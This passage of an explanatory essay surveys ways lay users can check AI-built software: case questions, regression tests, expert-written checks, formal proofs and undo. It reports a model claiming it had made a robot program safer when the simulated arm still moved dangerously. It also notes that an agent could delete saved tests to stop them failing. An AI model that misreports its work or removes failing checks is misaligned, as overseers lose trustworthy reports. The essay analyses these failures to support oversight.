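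A single wrong answer discards every correct program. If the secretary had a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, the right version would have about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of remaining after five questions. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore think a user must be able to skip a question. The system could also show the secretary the full list of cases at the end, when a mistaken answer might stand out.

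In a larger test with four models and no people, asking five questions raised the share of correct first programs by about 46 percentage points. But the reference solution supplied the answers, so the simulated user never made a mistake. The participants in the human study understood the tasks and could run the code, so neither test included lay users deciding what they wanted.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) treats TiCoder as the low-effort end of a range that runs from a few approved tests to a full logical specification. In one example, a user asks for the elements that two lists share. The request doesn't say whether the result may repeat an element, and the user settles this by rejecting a result that does. Each approved test rules out programs that get its case wrong, but it settles only that case.

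### Satisfying several readings at once

The system can sometimes avoid the question by acting in a way that fits every likely reading of the instruction. *NL2RCtrl*, from November 2026, does this for a simulated vehicle that moves between coloured regions and obstacles. A user states a requirement in words, a language model translates it into logic, and other software builds the program that steers the vehicle, called a controller.

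One requirement is to stay in the blue region until reaching the brown region. A strict reading requires the vehicle to reach brown eventually, while a looser one would let it stay in blue forever. A vehicle that stays in blue and then reaches brown satisfies both, so the strict reading is safe whichever the user meant. The method therefore doesn't need to identify the intended reading, as long as the combined specification is strict enough to guarantee that this reading is satisfied.

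The researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro translate each requirement ten times. Combining more of the resulting readings, starting with the most frequent, makes a violation less likely, but it also makes it more likely that no controller can satisfy them all. To choose the number, *k*, they used 300 calibration cases whose intended meaning was already known. For each *k*, they counted the failures, meaning cases where the method issued a controller from a specification that didn't guarantee the intended meaning. They then took the smallest *k* for which

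(failures + 1) / (300 + 1) ≤ risk limit

With a limit of 15%, this allows about 44 failures, and combining three readings was enough. With a limit of 10%, it allows about 29, and no number of readings achieved that. The method then refused every request. On 826 new specifications, the results were:

| Method | Controller issued | Controller issued without a guarantee of the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
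| One translation | 88.5% | 22.7% |
| Risk limit of 25% | 89.5% | 22.9% |
| Risk limit of 20% | 86.3% | 16.4% |
| Risk limit of 15% | 84.6% | 13.5% |
| Risk limit of 10% | 0% | 0% |

The guarantee limits the chance that the system both issues a controller and violates the user's meaning, not the share of issued controllers that are wrong. At the 15% limit, about 16% of issued controllers (13.5 / 84.6) lacked the guarantee, although some may still have behaved as intended.

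The guarantee also assumes that the new request and the model's translations of it could have been drawn from the same pool as the calibration cases, and that the software that builds the controllers never makes a mistake. To use the method for school apps, somebody would have to collect several hundred requests from school offices, establish what each office had meant, and repeat the calibration when the model changed. Even then, the 15% limit would apply to the average across all requests. If 5% of requests involved separated parents, a system could get all of those wrong and still stay within the limit.

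Combining readings of the secretary's notes would give access only to people whom every reading allows. This would shut out the barred father if even one reading accounted for court orders. If the readings contradicted each other, the secretary would still have to decide.

### Explanations and corrections as repeatable tests

The secretary can test her mail assistant's explanation about the trip fee by hand, but the product could run the test before showing her the explanation. It could remove the fee from the inhaler message, sort ten copies, and show her where they went. Running this test is safer than asking the model what it would do, because training models to predict their own behavior has so far worked better for yes-or-no questions than for open explanations.

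Ten runs can't establish much. If all ten copies went to the nurse, the true misfiling rate could still be about 26%, since a rate that high would produce the same result roughly 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). More runs would cost more, and the test covers only the edits somebody thought to try. But the test would give her a usable prediction, with evidence for it.

Corrections can become tests too. When the secretary says that the barred father must see nothing, the platform could save this as a regression test, a case it runs again after every change to the app. TiCoder returns the approved tests with the code partly for this purpose. If the agent later adds a page that shows the father his daughter's notes, the platform can refuse to publish it. The agent must not be able to edit or delete the saved cases, because deleting a case is the easiest way to stop it failing. The platform would also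 have to try each case on every route to the data, since a test of the notes page won't reveal that a new "download all sign-ups" button includes the notes.

The mail assistant is more difficult because a model has to decide each time whether a message is medical. Jin cites Multi-IF, a 2024 benchmark on which leading models' accuracy fell from 87.7% in the first exchange to 70.7% in the third as instructions accumulated. Newer models probably do better, but the assistant would still need regular checks. Jin's own measure, procedural conformance, compares a record of what the model did with the procedure its instructions describe. A product could run a similar check every night on a few old emails that the secretary has sorted by hand.

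It could also add an ordinary program that sends any message containing "inhaler" or "epilepsy" to the nurse, whatever folder the model chooses. The program would apply that rule every time, but it would miss a message from a parent who wrote "her puffer" instead.

### Checks that experts write once

More than half of the security flaws in the audit of vibe-coded apps broke a rule that the request hadn't mentioned. Lay users can't test for rules they have never heard of, but an expert can write the test once for everybody. Kim, White and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RoboCritics* with people programming a robot arm in plain language.

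In one system, GPT-4o writes a program for a robot arm and a simulation runs it. Five checks then examine the movement for collisions, excessive speed, gaps that could trap a hand, fast movements in the direction the gripper's fingers point, and use of too much space. Each check returns "OK", a warning or an error, with an explanation in words. If the user presses "Fix", the system sends the explanation to the model, which revises the program.

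Kim and colleagues recruited 18 people aged 19 to 68. Half had the checks and half did not. Each program could get up to two points per check, for a maximum of ten:

| Task | Without checks | With checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5.56 | 6.78 | 0.026 |
| Sorting apples | 5.44 | 6.67 | 0.027 |
| Preparing breakfast | 3.89 | 5.56 | 0.221 |

The same five checks produced both the feedback and the scores, so the feedback was likely to raise the scores. The score also doesn't measure whether the robot did its job, so an arm that never moved would probably score ten. Even the people who had the checks lost at least three points on average, so many of their programs still had problems.

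In a separate, more informative comparison without participants, Kim and colleagues put the rules into the model's prompt and told it to correct any violations itself. On three tasks, it stopped after an average of 2.3 attempts, with an average score of 6.3. It often wrote that it had made the program safer although the simulated arm still moved dangerously. With the outside checks, it used all five permitted attempts and scored 7.7. Neither method reliably removed the gaps that might trap a hand.

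Participants found the buttons easy to use, perhaps too easy. One admitted clicking "Fix" without analysing the problem and clicking again if that didn't work. Another got stuck because the repairs kept the arm away from an object when the sensible solution was to move over it.

An app-building platform could include similar checks. One check might create two invented families, log in as the first and request the second family's notes from the server. Another might try to open every page without logging in. The secretary would see a sentence such as "A stranger could read Anna's medical notes" instead of a warning about row-level security. These checks would find the open server, but no expert could write the check for the barred father in advance, because it depends on her school's records.

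### What a proof covers

A test tries some inputs, while a proof can cover every input of a given kind. In a machine-checked proof, each step is written in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People then need to trust the checker but not the model. Programmers have written the core of the checker for Lean, a widely used proof language, in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

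Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest use of this method so far on ordinary software. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

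Programmers had already written fuzz tests for these libraries, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the tests into formal specifications and wrote the proofs, and an independent checker called Rocq verified them. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory, which helps explain why ordinary testing had missed it.

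EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, from 239 starting points in the code and for all inputs under 64 MB. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux on one type of processor. The specification does not require correct output, so a decoder that turned every photograph upside down could satisfy it.

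The secretary's rule could also become a formal statement:

for every user *u* and child *c*: if the server sends *c*'s notes to *u*, then *u* is a parent of *c*

A proof of this would be very valuable because it would cover every family and every altered request, including those that honest parents never send. It would therefore rule out the open server. But the barred father is a parent, so the app could satisfy the statement and still show him his daughter's notes. An app that never showed anyone any notes would also satisfy it.

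Two better statements would be:

- if the server sends *c*'s notes to *u*, then *u* is a parent of *c* and no court order bars *u*
- if *u* is a parent of *c*, no court order bars *u*, and *u* asks for *c*'s notes, then the server sends them

She can't learn from a proof checker that she needs these statements instead of the first one, because it compares the code with the specification, neither of which contains what she meant. Even the better statements depend on the school's records. If nobody has entered the court order, the app will let the father in, as its specification requires.

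In *Cyber Defence*, Metz likewise says that commercial attempts to verify software require someone to first specify how an application should behave, and that its designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong. An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much this specification can help. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs that violated a rule the software was supposed to follow. When it tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 of the bugs with only the code and all 21 when the researchers also told it the rule. With ordinary code review, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training, but that wouldn't explain the difference, since it searched for the same bugs both times.

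Models are becoming good at writing specifications for well-described problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark. The secretary's two sentences are a harder case, because they don't contain the rule about court orders. Her answers about concrete cases could help here as well. A computer can check a formal statement against them, and would find that the first statement above lets in a father she had refused. She could then catch an error in the specification without reading any logic, as long as one of the cases exposed it.

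### Undo, permissions and their limits

Some mistakes will get past every question, test and proof. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed around that assumption. The system is a shell, a program for giving commands to a computer, and it accepts ordinary language. A user might ask it to delete all log files in a certain folder without specifying whether to include subfolders or hidden files, or what counts as a log file.

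NaSh has the model write a program for each request instead of letting it act directly. The program can then be run again in the same way, even if the model would have answered differently the second time. While the program runs, NaSh keeps the old version of every file the program changes. It then lists what the program added, changed or deleted. NaSh makes this list from the stored files, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model's explanation of what it did.

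The changes take effect at once, and the user can still reverse them much later. Holding all changes in a separate layer until the user approved them would hide them from other programs until then, and the user could no longer undo them after approval. Gyawali and colleagues chose long-lasting undo because people who don't see the commands may notice a mistake only after many further steps. Keeping old versions takes up disk space, which the user can free by deleting them, as when emptying a recycle bin.

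Undoing one step can break a later one. If the secretary's agent deletes a column of old phone numbers and then merges the remaining records, the restored numbers may not match the merged records. NaSh could detect that a later step had changed the same file, but not always that one step had depended on another.

Actions that reach beyond the computer are harder to undo. NaSh therefore blocks network access and contact with other running programs unless the user permits it. In the basic design, permission to use the network is all or nothing, so a user who lets a program download a public file also lets it send private ones. Gyawali and colleagues suggest asking before each outside action, and they hope online services will let users reverse actions before a stated deadline. An email service, for example, might hold the link to the trip app for ten minutes before sending it.

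Gyawali and colleagues describe a design but report no experiment, so we don't know whether lay users would understand the list of changes or find the right step to undo.

Permission settings can also fail without anyone noticing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes a review of 25 software projects in which Claude found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without warning or explanation. In 94 of these, one setting switched off a protection that another was supposed to provide. One such conflict, which had existed for 21 years, let anyone connect to a server that its administrator had set to require a certificate.

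These settings were for professional administrators, and a lay user is even less likely to spot such a conflict. The secretary should therefore test a limit by trying to break it. After she takes away the agent's permission to send email, she can ask it to send a message to her own address. The school should also reduce the possible harm, for example by having the agent build the app with invented families and by deleting the real notes after the trip.

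### An experiment on lay users

None of the studies above shows whether these mechanisms would help someone like the secretary. TiCoder's participants were programmers, and RoboCritics measured success with its own checks. A better experiment would recruit people who can't program and have them build something for their own work over several weeks, with invented personal data. One group would use an ordinary chatbot. Another would also get questions about cases, saved corrections, expert-written checks and undo. Each participant's files would contain a few facts, like the court order, that matter to the app but that nobody tells them to mention.

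The experiment would need three main measures, beginning with how well people predict the system. After using it for a while, participants would see new cases and give the probability that the system will do a certain thing, such as refuse a login. The researchers would then run each case and compute

error = (stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 80% gets an error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. This penalises false confidence, which matters because explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

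To measure how long corrections hold, the researchers would create new chances to break each one, in new chats, after unrelated changes and after an update to the model. Some participants will leave before any of their corrections fail, and simply dropping them from the results would make corrections look less durable than they are. The usual solution is to multiply the shares that survive each round:

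| Round | Corrections tested | Failures | Share still holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 18/20 = 90% |
| 2 | 18 | 1 | 90% × 17/18 = 85% |
| 3 (after participants with 5 corrections leave) | 12 | 3 | 85% × 9/12 = 64% |

To measure unnoticed faults, security experts would audit each app once its maker had declared it ready, and count the serious faults the maker didn't know about. The count per app is more useful than the percentage missed, because a maker who misses an app's only fault has missed 100% but still releases fewer faults than one who catches eight of ten. The researchers should also record how many people finished a working app, since a tool that refused every request would leave no faults.

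Such a study would need to be much larger than those with 15 or 18 people. Suppose 60% of apps from the chatbot group contained a serious unnoticed fault, and the extra mechanisms reduced this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 97 people per group. If the mechanisms reduced it only to 50%, they would need about 390 per group.
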